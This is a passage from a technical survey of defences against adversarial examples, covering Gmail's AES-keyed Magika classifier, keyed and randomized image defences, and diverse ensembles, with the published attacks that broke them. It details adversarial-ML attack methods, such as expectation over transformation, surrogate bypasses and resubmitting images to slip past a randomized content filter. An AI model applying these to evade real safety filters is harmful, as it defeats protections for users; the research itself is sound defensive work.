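The defence that Google eventually deployed in Gmail combines a private input format with a secret key. It uses the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher that scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes. Each round of AES substitutes, reorders and mixes the bytes and combines them with key material. Standard AES has at least ten rounds, while the Gmail defence uses one.

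Before classification, the system splits Magika's 1,536 input bytes into 96 blocks and scrambles each block with one round of AES, using a key that Google keeps private. The network trains on inputs scrambled with the same key, so it learns to recognise file types in scrambled form. A standard AES round spreads a change in one byte to four bytes of the block, and a second round spreads it to all sixteen. Without the key, an attacker cannot work out exactly what the network will receive after a given change. Surrogates trained under other keys learn to respond to different patterns.

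Nasr and colleagues tested this against an attacker who knew the design and trained 512 surrogates with different keys and random starting points. When the attacker looked for changes that fooled all the surrogates together, changing 50 bytes fooled the target only about 20% of the time. Some of these successes may not have been transfer, since randomly changing many bytes also caused errors. The extra round took less than a microsecond per file.

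The comparison with hidden offsets is not quite even, because the attacker in the hidden-offset test had up to 4,096 surrogates, eight times as many as in the AES test. An attacker with more computing power might therefore do better than 20%, but would have to improve a lot to match the results against the other private changes.

More rounds of encryption would scramble the input more thoroughly, but they significantly reduced the model's accuracy. To preserve accuracy, the deployed system also encrypts each 16-byte block separately, so identical blocks always produce the same output. Cryptographers usually avoid this method because it leaves patterns visible, but the classifier relies on those patterns. When Nasr and colleagues tried a method that makes each block depend on the one before it, accuracy fell sharply.

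Nasr and colleagues claim only that publishing Magika should no longer help an attacker against the version in Gmail. Attacks built on unrelated models might still transfer, and an attacker who obtained both the parameters and the key could still carry out a white-box attack. A query attack with a large enough budget could also succeed. Nasr and colleagues expect attackers who target the deployed model directly to do better than those who rely on transfer. Their appendix discusses how much searching an attack needs and how attackers might proceed without gradients, but it gives no success rate for a direct attack on the AES-protected model. This gap is important because the defence is, by their account, already in production.

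They also suspect that the method works partly because file types differ so much. A PDF and a ZIP archive remain easy to tell apart after one round of scrambling, but images of two dog breeds may not.

### Earlier keyed defences and how they failed

Researchers had been putting secret keys into image classifiers for several years before the Gmail study. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) shuffled all the pixels of each picture into an order set by a secret key and trained the classifier on the shuffled pictures. Citing Kerckhoffs, they assumed the attacker knew everything except the key. On handwritten digits, error rates under attack fell from 92–100% to 9–18%, while the error rate on unaltered digits rose from 1% to at most 3%.

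Networks can still recognise digits after such shuffling, but not most pictures, because it destroys the local patterns that image networks rely on. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) tested the method in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, and it correctly classified only 65% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 10% of ImageNet pictures. They proposed dividing each picture into small blocks and applying the same keyed change inside every block, which leaves the blocks in place. One version shuffled the values in each block, another inverted half of them, and a third replaced half of them using a keyed lookup table.

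With blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, the lookup version classified 92.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly without an attack and 91.5% under a gradient attack with a budget of 8/255. An adversarially trained model scored 46.4% under the same kind of attack. This comparison favours the lookup version, because the attacker had to guess its key but knew everything about the adversarially trained model.

AprilPyone and Kiya also found that larger blocks could make the inversion version much weaker. A 4 by 4 block of colour pixels contains 48 values, and there are about 2⁴⁵ ways to choose half of them to invert. The attack succeeded 4.6% of the time against blocks of this size. A 16 by 16 block allows about 2⁷⁶³ choices, yet the attack succeeded 99% of the time with a different key from the defender's.

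Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, broke the shuffling version without finding its key, which is one of about 10⁶¹ ways to shuffle the values in a 4 by 4 block. They gave the attacker the network's parameters, as AprilPyone and Kiya had done. The attacker kept those parameters fixed and trained a substitute for the secret shuffling step until the two together classified ordinary pictures correctly. The attacker knew every part of this combination and could therefore compute its input gradients and build adversarial examples in the usual way. These examples reduced the real system's accuracy from 97% to zero.

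Taran and colleagues had warned of a similar attack, in which someone who could observe the shuffled pictures could train a "bypass" around the secret step. They assumed that defenders would keep those pictures hidden, but the attack by Rusu and colleagues needed only the parameters.

Rusu and colleagues also proposed a keyed defence called LINAC. For each picture, it trains a small network to reproduce the colours, starting from a secret random seed, and gives the classifier that network's internal values instead of the pixels. The classifier was 93% accurate with the right seed. When they tried 100,000 random seeds, its accuracy averaged 30% and never exceeded 57%, so guessing the seed was not a promising attack. They then attacked the defended model in several other ways on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255.

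| Source of the attack | Accuracy of the LINAC model |
|---|---|
| No attack | 93.1% |
| Ordinary model | 81.9% |
| Ten LINAC models with other keys | 75.6% |
| One adversarially trained model | 39.2% |
| All 23 surrogates | 37.0% |
| Trained substitute for the secret step | 35.3% |

If Rusu and colleagues had tested only surrogates that copied the defence with other keys, they would have concluded that LINAC gave about twice the protection it did. The most damaging single surrogate did not use LINAC. Nasr and colleagues reported their AES result for surrogates that copied the defence, and did not establish how well attacks from unrelated models would work. Rusu and colleagues claim only that LINAC hinders the attacks they tried, not that it is robust.

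In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) accepted that well-designed adaptive attacks could bypass the earlier block method. Their new method also keeps the network's first and last layers secret but leaves the layers in between public. With a single key, it classified 72.0% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 80.2% for the undefended network. Accuracy was 64.7% under attacks built on the public network and 70.7% when the attacker copied the defence with a guessed key. MaungMaung and colleagues say the method needs further testing against adaptive attacks.

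Hiding more of the network does not stop an attacker who can send queries. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Iijima, Shiota and Kiya, 2024) reports that a single keyed model scored about 94% on CIFAR-10 under a gradient attack by someone without the key, but 0.43% under a query attack. The defended system applies the key to every picture it receives, including the attacker's, so the attacker can tell from its answers whether each change to a picture helped. Gmail's model handles a different task and may not fail in the same way, but the image results are a good reason to test whether it does.

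### A keyed defence without a cipher's assurance

The Gmail defence largely follows Kerckhoffs's principle. Its code is public, the attacker in the tests knew the whole design, and the key is a small value that Google can replace. Replacing the key means retraining the model, which would be expensive for a very large model but is practical for Magika, a network small enough that the researchers trained hundreds of copies.

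However, Google keeps the trained parameters private as well as the key. The shuffling defence failed once the attacker had the parameters, even though the key stayed secret. Nasr and colleagues report no equivalent test of AES preprocessing. If the same attack worked against AES preprocessing, a leak of the parameters alone would defeat it, and the system would not satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle.

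Using AES also gives less assurance than the name suggests. Nobody has proved that even the full cipher is unbreakable, but cryptographers have attacked it publicly for more than two decades without finding a practical break. They can also prove that many larger systems are secure as long as AES is. A single round of AES has no such record, and cryptographers regard it as weak.

Full AES would not solve the problem either, because encryption and classification have conflicting requirements. A good cipher makes its output look random to anyone without the key. A classifier that works on the scrambled file has to tell a PDF from a ZIP archive, so some of the original patterns must survive. An attacker only needs to cause a wrong label, which does not require reading the scrambled data or recovering the key. A cipher that turns a one-byte change into sixteen different bytes may make such errors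 more likely. Nasr and colleagues limited the number of rounds because the full cipher would have made the model too sensitive to tiny changes.

Cryptography may still offer a sounder basis for such defences. Rusu and colleagues cite theoretical work by Garg and others, who argue that a classifier could be secure even though adversarial examples exist, because finding them would take too much computation, but note that nobody has yet built such a classifier for ordinary images. Until someone does, the evidence for a keyed model comes from experiments with particular attacks, and a new kind of attack can overturn it, as the bypass did for pixel shuffling.

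### A different model for each customer

Gmail can keep its model on its own servers, but a carmaker or phone company has to ship the model inside its products. An attacker can buy the product, extract the model and attack it directly. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *What's in the box?!*, proposed giving customers different models at random, so that an attacker who breaks one learns little about the rest. They call such models adversarially disjoint.

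They trained between three and eight models together on CIFAR-10. The training rewarded accuracy and penalised both aligned gradients and attacks on one model that increased the error of another. With only the penalty on aligned gradients, models classified just 21% of pictures correctly when the attack came from another member of the set. With only the penalty on transfer, the figure was 86%, and with both penalties it was 96%. They attribute the 21% figure to the fact that a model's error does not rise in a straight line, so two gradients at right angles can both lead to mistakes. Other defences that aim only to reduce gradient alignment may have the same weakness.

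The models gave no protection to the customer whose model the attacker held. In the set of eight, a 20-step attack reduced that model's accuracy to essentially zero, while the other seven averaged 89.9%. If the attacker doesn't know which model a victim has, the expected accuracy is

(1 × 0% + 7 × 89.9%) / 8 ≈ 78.7%

A comparable set of adversarially trained models averaged about 55%, and was less accurate on unaltered pictures, at 85% compared with 93.5%. However, the adversarially trained models gave every customer partial protection, while the disjoint set left about one customer in eight with none.

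The protection also depends on how many versions the attacker can obtain. In a set of four models, an attacker with three reduced the accuracy of those three to about zero, but the fourth still classified 97% of pictures correctly. An attacker with all four could fool every model with the same picture. Abdelnabi and Fritz assumed that attackers had no access to the training data. This assumption is generous to the defence, given that attackers in the Magika results gained most by training many surrogates on their own data.

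Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Sitatapatra*, pursued a similar aim by building secret keys into the networks. An attacker with access to one protected system could still find adversarial examples by observing its inputs and outputs, but these would not transfer to a system with a different key. The researchers thought it impractical to give every unit of a cheap mass-market product its own key. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) suggests a coarser division, with one version of a product for the mass market and another for industry, and a change of key when attacks appear. Every mass-market customer would then share the same weaknesses, which an attacker could study by buying a single unit.

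## Randomness in the defence

A secret key makes a model different from the attacker's surrogates, but the difference is the same for every input, so an attacker can study it. A defender can also change the system's behaviour with each input, as the marketplace would by resizing each upload at random. There is then no lasting secret to steal, because the marketplace itself doesn't know in advance which size the filter will use.

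### Random resizing

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) noted in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* that many-step attacks tend to overfit to the exact network the attacker used. They reasoned that slightly changing a picture's size or position might spoil the attack's perturbation, and that choosing the change at random would stop the attacker from accounting for it.

Their defence takes a picture of 299 by 299 pixels, resizes it to a random size r between 299 and 330, and adds a border of zeros to bring it to 331 by 331, with the picture at a random position inside. A picture of size r fits in (332 − r)² positions. Over all the sizes, this gives

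33² + 32² + … + 2² = 12,528

possible patterns. The classifier needs no retraining and hardly any extra computation. On ImageNet pictures that the Inception-v3 network had classified correctly, the defence cost only 2.7 percentage points of accuracy. Xie and colleagues then attacked it with full knowledge of the network's parameters.

| What the attacker prepared for | Accuracy, many-step attack | Accuracy, one-step attack |
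|---|---|---|
| The network without the defence | 96.9% | 52.4% |
| One fixed pattern | 97.4% | 51.8% |
| 21 patterns at once | 62.9% | 32.8% |

Without the defence, the many-step attack reduced accuracy to zero and the one-step attack reduced it to 33%. The defence worked very well against the many-step attack, which overfits most, as long as the attacker prepared for at most one pattern. Preparing for 21 patterns, less than 0.2% of the total, raised that attack's success rate from about 3% to 37%. Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all the patterns "computationally impossible", because it would take extremely long and might never converge.

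One entry in a contest at the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference combined random resizing with an adversarially trained model. It scored 0.924 out of 1, while the adversarially trained model alone scored 0.773 and came 56th. The contest report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), lists the combined entry in second place. Every defence received the same adversarial pictures, so no attacker had tailored them to random resizing.

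### Expectation over transformation

The standard way to defeat a random defence is expectation over transformation, a method that came from work on physical objects. A camera may see an object from any angle, so an attacker who wants to disguise it needs a pattern that works from all of them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced the method for finding such patterns in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, and used it to make three-dimensional objects that fooled classifiers from many viewpoints.

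Against a random defence, an attacker with a copy of the model proceeds as follows:

1. Draw m random transformations, t₁ to tₘ, in the same way that the defence draws them.
2. Apply each one to the current picture x and compute the input gradient of the model's loss, tracing it back through the transformation to the original pixels.
3. Average the m gradients.
4. Change every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that the average indicates, without exceeding the perturbation budget.
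5. Draw new transformations and repeat.

In symbols, each step replaces x with

x + α · sign( (1/m) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ J(f(tⱼ(x)), y) )

An attacker who knows how the defence chooses a transformation can succeed without guessing which one it will use, by finding a perturbation that works for most of the choices.

The simplified calculation for averaging several surrogates also explains why averaging gradients over random transformations works. Suppose that the gradient under each transformation is a shared direction of length 1 plus independent noise with variance s. The average of m gradients then has a cosine of 1/√(1 + s/m) with the shared direction. With s = 4, the cosine is 0.45 for one transformation, 0.85 for ten and 0.95 for forty. An attacker has to find or train each extra surrogate, but needs only one more gradient computation for each extra transformation.

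In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used this method to bypass random resizing. They found that the 21-pattern attack had overfitted to those patterns, and avoided this by sampling from the whole distribution.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, reran earlier attacks on five random defences. The original attack on random resizing took 1,000 steps with 30 transformations each, or 30,000 gradient computations, and succeeded every time. An ordinary attack with one random transformation per step also succeeded every time after 200 steps, so it can have used at most 200 of the defence's 12,528 patterns. On the other four defences, ordinary attacks succeeded between 96.1% and 100% of the time, though some needed thousands of steps. When each step is small and uses a fresh transformation,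 the steps average out the randomness.

### The Barrage of Random Transforms

A defender could add more randomness if these defences had too little. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) combined many individually weak defences into one. The system has a pool of 25 transformations, such as adding noise, reducing the number of colours and altering the picture's frequencies. For each picture, it picks several and applies them in random order with random settings.

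NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, an article about the same project, reports that the team could always defeat each transformation on its own, but expected attackers to struggle to find one perturbation that worked against all the combinations. With ten transformations per picture, the model correctly classified 36% of ImageNet pictures under attack, compared with 16% for five transformations and zero for the undefended network. Targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label, never succeeded. Accuracy without an attack fell from 76% to 65%.

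The Barrage's reported 24-fold improvement compares the 36% with 1.5% for an adversarially trained network, so the ratio is large in large part because the comparison model was very weak. The team also argued that attacking the defence takes a great deal of computation. Their attacks, which used expectation over transformation with 40 samples, already took almost a year of computing time on NVIDIA's DGX machines. They compared this with cryptography, where a defence can succeed by making an attack require too much computation to attempt.

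But the attacks were weaker than they seemed. Some transformations, such as JPEG compression, have no useful gradient, so Raff and colleagues trained a small network to imitate each transformation and used that network's gradient instead. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) rebuilt the Barrage and tested this method on Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255.

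| Gradient used for the transformations | Accuracy of the rebuilt Barrage |
|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% |
| Imitation networks for most of them | 52.3% |
| None (treat every transformation as leaving the picture unchanged) | 36.5% |
| Exact where one exists, imitation elsewhere | 25.2% |

Attacks that ignored the transformations did more damage than attacks that imitated them with neural networks. One reason is that each pixel in an imitation network's output depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, while cropping and rescaling a picture 224 pixels wide can move its contents much further. An attack that computes its gradient through several such networks in a row also accumulates their errors.

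Sitawarin and colleagues then designed the strongest defence of this kind they could, so that their results would not depend on the Barrage's particular settings. They assembled 33 transformations, keeping to ones with usable gradients, and used an automated search to tune their strengths and probabilities. Ordinary expectation over transformation lowered this defence's accuracy from 89% to 71%, while their own attack lowered it to 6%.

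The new attack treats the defence as an endless collection of slightly different models and looks for a perturbation that transfers among them. It averages the model's scores over the random transformations and then computes the loss, whereas the ordinary method computes a loss for each transformation and averages the losses. The loss is the highest score for a wrong category minus the score for the right one. The attack also borrows a technique from transfer attacks that gives more weight to the parts of the gradient that vary least between models, and it combines several kinds of momentum to smooth out the remaining noise. Accuracy fell only to 23% with the improved momentum alone, and to 51% with the other changes but no momentum.

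Standard testing tools can badly overestimate the robustness of a random defence. The tuned defence kept 85% accuracy against AutoAttack, a widely used collection of attacks, even when AutoAttack averaged over ten transformations at a time. AutoAttack stops attacking an image after the first misclassification, which may be due to chance when the model is random.

An adversarially trained model without randomness kept 37% accuracy on Imagenette at the same budget, though under a different attack suited to fixed models. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, the random defence did better, keeping 30% accuracy, against 45% for the adversarially trained model. Combining the two methods gave 41% on CIFAR-10 but only 9% on Imagenette. Adversarial training needs strong attacks, and the new attack took more than 1,000 steps to reach full strength, while Sitawarin and colleagues could run only 50 steps during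 training.

### How training removes the protection

A network that has never seen swirled, noisy or recoloured pictures makes many mistakes on them, so the defender trains it on transformed pictures until its accuracy recovers. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection. A classifier F is invariant to a set of random transformations if, for every transformation t in the set and every input x,

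F(t(x)) = F(x)

If a random transformation never changes the model's answer, the attacker can ignore it. The defence becomes less effective as the model learns to cope with the transformation.

They prove this trade-off for a simple case. Each input is a single number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on +1 for one category and −1 for the other. The classifier uses only the number's sign, and the attacker may shift the number by up to ε. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. The table applies their formulas to ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, values chosen for illustration.

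| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Correct answers that survive an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Retrained for the random number | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, the share of correct answers that an attack fails to overturn. By that measure, the random number helps at first, retraining removes part of the benefit, and the majority vote removes the rest. With these values, the last column shows that the random classifier is right less often under attack than the undefended one until the majority vote makes the two equal. The random number mostly spoils answers that were close to the boundary, and the attacker cannot overturn an answer that is already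 wrong.

This toy example has only one input number, and real networks never become perfectly invariant. But the same thing happened when Gao and colleagues tested the Barrage with up to six transformations on Imagenette. After training on transformed pictures, the model's ordinary accuracy rose above 90% and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. Random noise gave a similar but weaker result. At high noise levels, a targeted attack was almost impossible before training but much more effective afterwards. They did not train the full 25-transformation version because it required too much computation.

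This argument does not apply to some methods, such as randomized smoothing, whose guarantee does not depend on surprising the attacker. Gao and colleagues also suggest splitting a task into independent parts, such as separate frequency bands in speech recognition, and choosing among them at random. If the model performs well on each part and attacks on one part do not transfer to another, the attacker has to defeat all of them within the same budget.

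### Repeated attempts

Randomness also gives a persistent attacker another chance with the same input, which a fixed model does not. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. The attacker needs no gradients or surrogate model and simply resubmits one picture until the model gets it wrong.

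Suppose a random classifier has probability p of labelling a given picture correctly and makes a fresh random draw each time. The probability that it is right on all of N attempts is

pᴺ

If a randomised filter catches the gun with probability p = 0.95 on each upload, independently of the others, it catches all N = 20 uploads with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. The gun therefore gets through at least once with a probability of 64%. Raising p to 0.99 helps, but the filter then has only a 37% chance of catching all of 100 attempts. A fixed classifier gives the same answer every time, so if it catches the gun once, uploading the same picture again achieves nothing.

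How much repeated attempts weaken a real system depends on how its errors are spread across pictures. Suppose a random filter is right 95% of the time on average across 100 adversarial pictures. If it has the same 95% chance on each picture, it will be right on all 20 of an attacker's attempts for only about 36 of them. If it is always right on 90 pictures and right half the time on the other ten, the average is still 95%, but the attacker can get only those ten through. Averaging many random draws for each answer makes the filter as reliable on most pictures as it is on those 90, but takes more computation.

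Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on a form of randomized smoothing that classifies several noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 picture and takes a majority vote. They compared it with a version that used the same noise every time. As the number of attempts grew, the random version's accuracy fell below the fixed version's at every setting they tried, including the 100 copies per answer that the method's inventors used.

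An operator could store its first answer to each file and return the same answer to later copies. But a seller can change one pixel and submit the result as a new file, so the operator would also have to recognise near-duplicates.

### Taking the randomness out

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether random defences owe their strength to randomness. They took three defences, replaced the random noise in each with noise that stayed the same for every prediction, and attacked both versions on CIFAR-10. If randomness made the defences strong, the fixed versions should have been much easier to fool.

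For randomized smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust once the system averaged five or more noisy copies. They were also nearly identical for a defence that adds noise to a picture and then adjusts the picture to look more like the training data. Randomness made a clear difference for the third defence, DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by cleaning up noise.

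| Noise used by DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fresh random noise each time | 88% |
| One fixed pattern | 67% |
| Two fixed patterns, used in turn | 83% |

DiffPure performed as well with three noise patterns used in turn as it did with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of its robustness comes from the cleaning step, which is a fair conclusion from 67 points out of 88. Their more general claim, that removing randomness does not reduce robustness, fits the other two defences better than it fits DiffPure.

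The remaining 21 points may not all be real protection either. The 88% comes from one of the attacks in AutoAttack, which Sitawarin and colleagues found to be weak against random defences. Some of the gap between fixed and random noise could therefore exist because the attack works poorly when the model's answers change, and a stronger attack might close the gap.

Randomized smoothing loses its certificate if the noise is fixed, because its proof requires fresh random samples. The attacks in these tests still did no better against the fixed version than against the one with fresh noise.

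A defence without randomness is easier to check. Lucas and colleagues developed a brute-force search that works only on models that always give the same output for the same input. The search picks one to six directions in the space of possible images and tests a grid of points along them. If it finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, the defence is probably hiding its gradients rather than removing the weaknesses.

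They tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of a network. The grid search found 95% of the pictures that any method showed to be vulnerable, while a single run of a gradient attack found 63%. On an undefended model, the figures were 98% and 92%. They recommend avoiding randomness where possible and testing a fixed version alongside any random one.

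### Attackers with less information

Most of this evidence concerns attackers who have a copy of the model and know how the defence draws its random numbers. In the blog post *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao and colleagues accept that randomness makes attacks harder for someone who has neither the model nor this knowledge.

Suppose a query attack tries a small change that would lower the score for "gun" by 0.01, but randomness in the defence makes each score vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, which hides the effect. The attacker has to average about 50 comparisons to reduce the noise to 0.01, the same size as the effect. An attack that would have needed 1,000 queries therefore needs about 50,000, which gives the operator a far better chance of noticing it.

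Keeping the defence's random noise the same for each picture stops an attacker from succeeding by resubmitting that picture, but it also gives a query attack consistent answers to learn from. Which problem matters more depends on the system. Repetition is less of a risk when the operator can limit each customer to a few attempts than when anyone can use the service thousands of times a day.

Gao and colleagues add that an attacker may be able to work out the transformations from the target's outputs and then do the averaging offline. A defender can make this harder by changing the set of transformations over time.

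Randomness also disrupts transfer attacks that don't account for it, as the 96.9% accuracy of random resizing showed. But Lucas and colleagues note that later work overcame random resizing by including its transformations in the attack, and newer transfer attacks such as OPS also use random transformations. These attacks prepare for random changes whether or not the target makes any, so results against older transfer attacks probably overstate the protection randomness provides now.

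### DRIFT and SAFER

Averaging works because the gradients under different transformations share a common component. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) tries to remove it by placing a small set of learned filters, four in the main tests, in front of an existing classifier. Training rewards correct answers and resistance to attacks on the original classifier, and it penalises the squared cosine between gradients that pass through different filters. If the penalty works, the gradients an attacker averages over the filters do little to reinforce one another.

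They tested it on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. Without an attack, the ResNet-v2 network with DRIFT classified 84.7% of pictures correctly.

| Defence of ResNet-v2 | Accuracy, attacker unaware of the defence | Accuracy, attack averages over the randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Barrage, five transformations | 23.3% | 6.0% |
| DiffPure | 65.4% | 36.4% |
| DRIFT without the gradient penalties | 75.7% | 3.7% |
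| DRIFT | 76.2% | 53.8% |

The two DRIFT rows are the most informative because they differ only in the penalties. They score almost the same against an unaware attacker, so that test can't be used to tell whether the gradients disagree. When the attack uses averaging, the version without penalties loses nearly all of its score, while the full version loses 22 points.

The 53.8% is only an upper limit on DRIFT's robustness. Guesmi and Shafique used 40 steps per attack, whereas the attack by Sitawarin and colleagues on random transformations kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Because DRIFT has only four filters, an attacker can also compute the gradient through each one, without sampling, and look for a perturbation that defeats all four. Penalising aligned gradients was not enough by itself to protect the disjoint models of Abdelnabi and Fritz. Guesmi and Shafique did check that the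 gradients near each picture were neither vanishing nor misleading, which makes the simplest kinds of gradient masking less likely.

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) presents SAFER, a defence for models that keep adjusting to the inputs they receive after deployment. Such a model may learn from an adversarial picture and then make mistakes on later pictures as well. SAFER makes four randomly altered copies of each picture, for example by blurring it or adding noise. It compares the network's internal responses to the copies and the original, discards the version that agrees least with the others, and combines the predictions for the rest.

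The tests of SAFER used transfer attacks from a surrogate model trained on similar data, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. On a set of art paintings, the accuracy of Tent, a self-adjusting method, fell from 84% to 5% when every picture was adversarial. With SAFER, Tent scored 80% without an attack and 72% under attack.

Randomness may account for only a small part of SAFER's gain. Averaged over four styles of picture, Tent scored 28% under attack on its own, 80% with SAFER, and 76% when each picture was compressed as a JPEG instead. JPEG compression at a fixed setting involves no randomness. It probably works here because the attacker built the perturbations without allowing for it.

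SAFER's protection stayed about the same when the attacker used the stronger AutoAttack on the surrogate. But Koziak and Guo report that it collapsed when the attacker knew about the defence and averaged over its random copies. They claim protection only against transfer attacks by someone who does not have the deployed model.

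## Combining several models

A defender can also run several different models and either combine their outputs in a vote, usually by averaging their scores, or pick one model at random to answer each input. A perturbation then has to mislead either enough models to change the combined answer or whichever model the system picks. Both designs work only if attacks transfer poorly between the models.

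Simply adding ordinary models gives little protection. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) tested voting ensembles on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their transfer attack used ten surrogate models, and their query attack made up to 500 queries per image.

| Models | Training data for each | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, transfer attack | Accuracy, query attack |
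|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 3 | All | 95% | 0% | 37% |
| 7 | All | 96% | 0% | 40% |
| 3 | A separate third | 92% | 7% | 48% |
| 7 | A separate seventh | 86% | 63% | 41% |

Seven models trained on the same data resisted the transfer attack no better than one. Giving each model its own share of the data helped a lot, but lowered ordinary accuracy by ten percentage points. However, the surrogates used default training settings. An attacker who knew about the split could train surrogates on small shares of similar data, much as the attackers in the Magika tests copied each private change.

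### Training the members to differ

Several researchers have tried to push the members apart during training. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, wanted the members to agree on the right label but disagree about the wrong ones. Shown a dog, one member might give its leftover probability to "car", "frog" and "ship", and another to "plane", "truck" and "cat". Their method, called ADP, trains all members together to minimise

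(sum of the members' classification errors) − α · H − β · log D

D measures diversity as the squared volume spanned by the members' lists of probabilities for the wrong labels, with each list scaled to length 1. For two members it equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine between their lists, so it is 0 if both distribute probability over the wrong labels in the same proportions and 1 if they give probability to no wrong label in common. H is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over the labels. Pang and colleagues proved that the method needs the H term, because without it the best solution gives all the probability to the right label, leaving none on the wrong labels for D to diversify.

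A simple calculation shows how this could help. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of "dog" to d in each of three members. If they all give the remaining probability to the same wrong label, that label wins once d falls below 1/2. If each gives it to a different wrong label, "dog" keeps the highest average probability until d falls below 1/4. The attacker then has to lower d further, but the objective does nothing to make that difficult. It also doesn't ensure that the members still disagree once the attacker has changed the picture.

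Pang and colleagues tested ADP with three small networks on CIFAR-10. Under a ten-step white-box attack with a budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 2.6/255), they reported 48.4% accuracy, compared with 23.4% for an ordinary ensemble. Accuracy without an attack did not fall. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, later tested ADP with 50 steps at the same budget and reported 9.0% accuracy. The two set-ups may have differed in other ways, but Yang and colleagues also found that ADP did much worse against attacks with many steps.

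### Why the members also have to be smooth

Yang and colleagues set out to reduce transfer between the members directly. For each pair of models, F and G, their training adds a penalty to the classification error:

λₐ · |R| + λ_b · max (‖g_F‖ + ‖g_G‖)

R is the gradient alignment between the two models at the training picture, and g_F and g_G are their input gradients. The maximum is over all pictures within a small distance of the training picture. The first term uses the absolute value of R because minimising R itself would drive the two gradients in opposite directions and make the models contradict each other. Minimising the second term shrinks the gradients at the nearby picture where they are largest, which makes both models smoother.

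The second term is necessary because gradients that are perpendicular at one point may not be perpendicular a short distance away. If a model's gradient changes direction quickly, an attacker who changes the input slightly may find a direction that harms both models. Two models can also have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere and still have category boundaries very close together.

Yang and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how often a targeted attack transfers. For small budgets, the probability is at most

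(e_F + e_G) / (ℓ − ε · B · (1 + √((1 + R)/2)) − β · ε²)

e_F and e_G are the models' average losses on ordinary pictures, ℓ is the smallest loss either model assigns to the attacker's chosen label before the attack, B is the largest gradient size, and β measures how fast the gradients can change. R is now the highest alignment anywhere. A larger denominator lowers the limit, so a defender wants the two subtracted terms to be small. Lowering R from 1 to 0 reduces the bracket from 2 to about 1.71, which shrinks the first term by less than 15%, while halving B halves that term. Judging by this limit, alignment seems to be a less powerful control than gradient size, though actual transfer may be much rarer than the limit.

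The experiments on CIFAR-10 agree with the theory:

| Training method | One step, budget 0.02 | 50 steps, budget 0.01 | 50 steps, budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse outputs (ADP) | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| Low alignment only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Low alignment, small gradients at the training pictures | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| Low alignment, small gradients around them (TRS) | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

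The figures are robust accuracy under white-box attack. The version that only reduced alignment beat TRS against the one-step attack but failed completely against the 50-step attack, so a defender who tested with only the one-step attack would have chosen the wrong method.

Small gradients throughout a picture's neighbourhood also make a single model robust. Yang and colleagues report that the smoothness term contributed slightly more to the result than the alignment term, though both mattered. The most successful way of making members different thus depends heavily on making each one harder to fool. Even so, TRS kept only 15.1% accuracy at a budget of 0.02, which is smaller than the 8/255 (about 0.03) common in tests on CIFAR-10.

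Zimmer and Karame start from nearly the same limit and reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that less smooth models resist transfer better. A less smooth target alone raises the limit, so their argument must depend on such a target also being less aligned with the attacker's surrogates, which are usually smooth. In their experiments, cutting the learning rate (the size of each training step) from 0.1 to 0.0001 made a single model less smooth and raised its accuracy under transfer attack from 0% to 48%. But its accuracy under query attack fell from 26% to 13%, because a query attack works on the target itself and gains nothing from a surrogate's smoothness.

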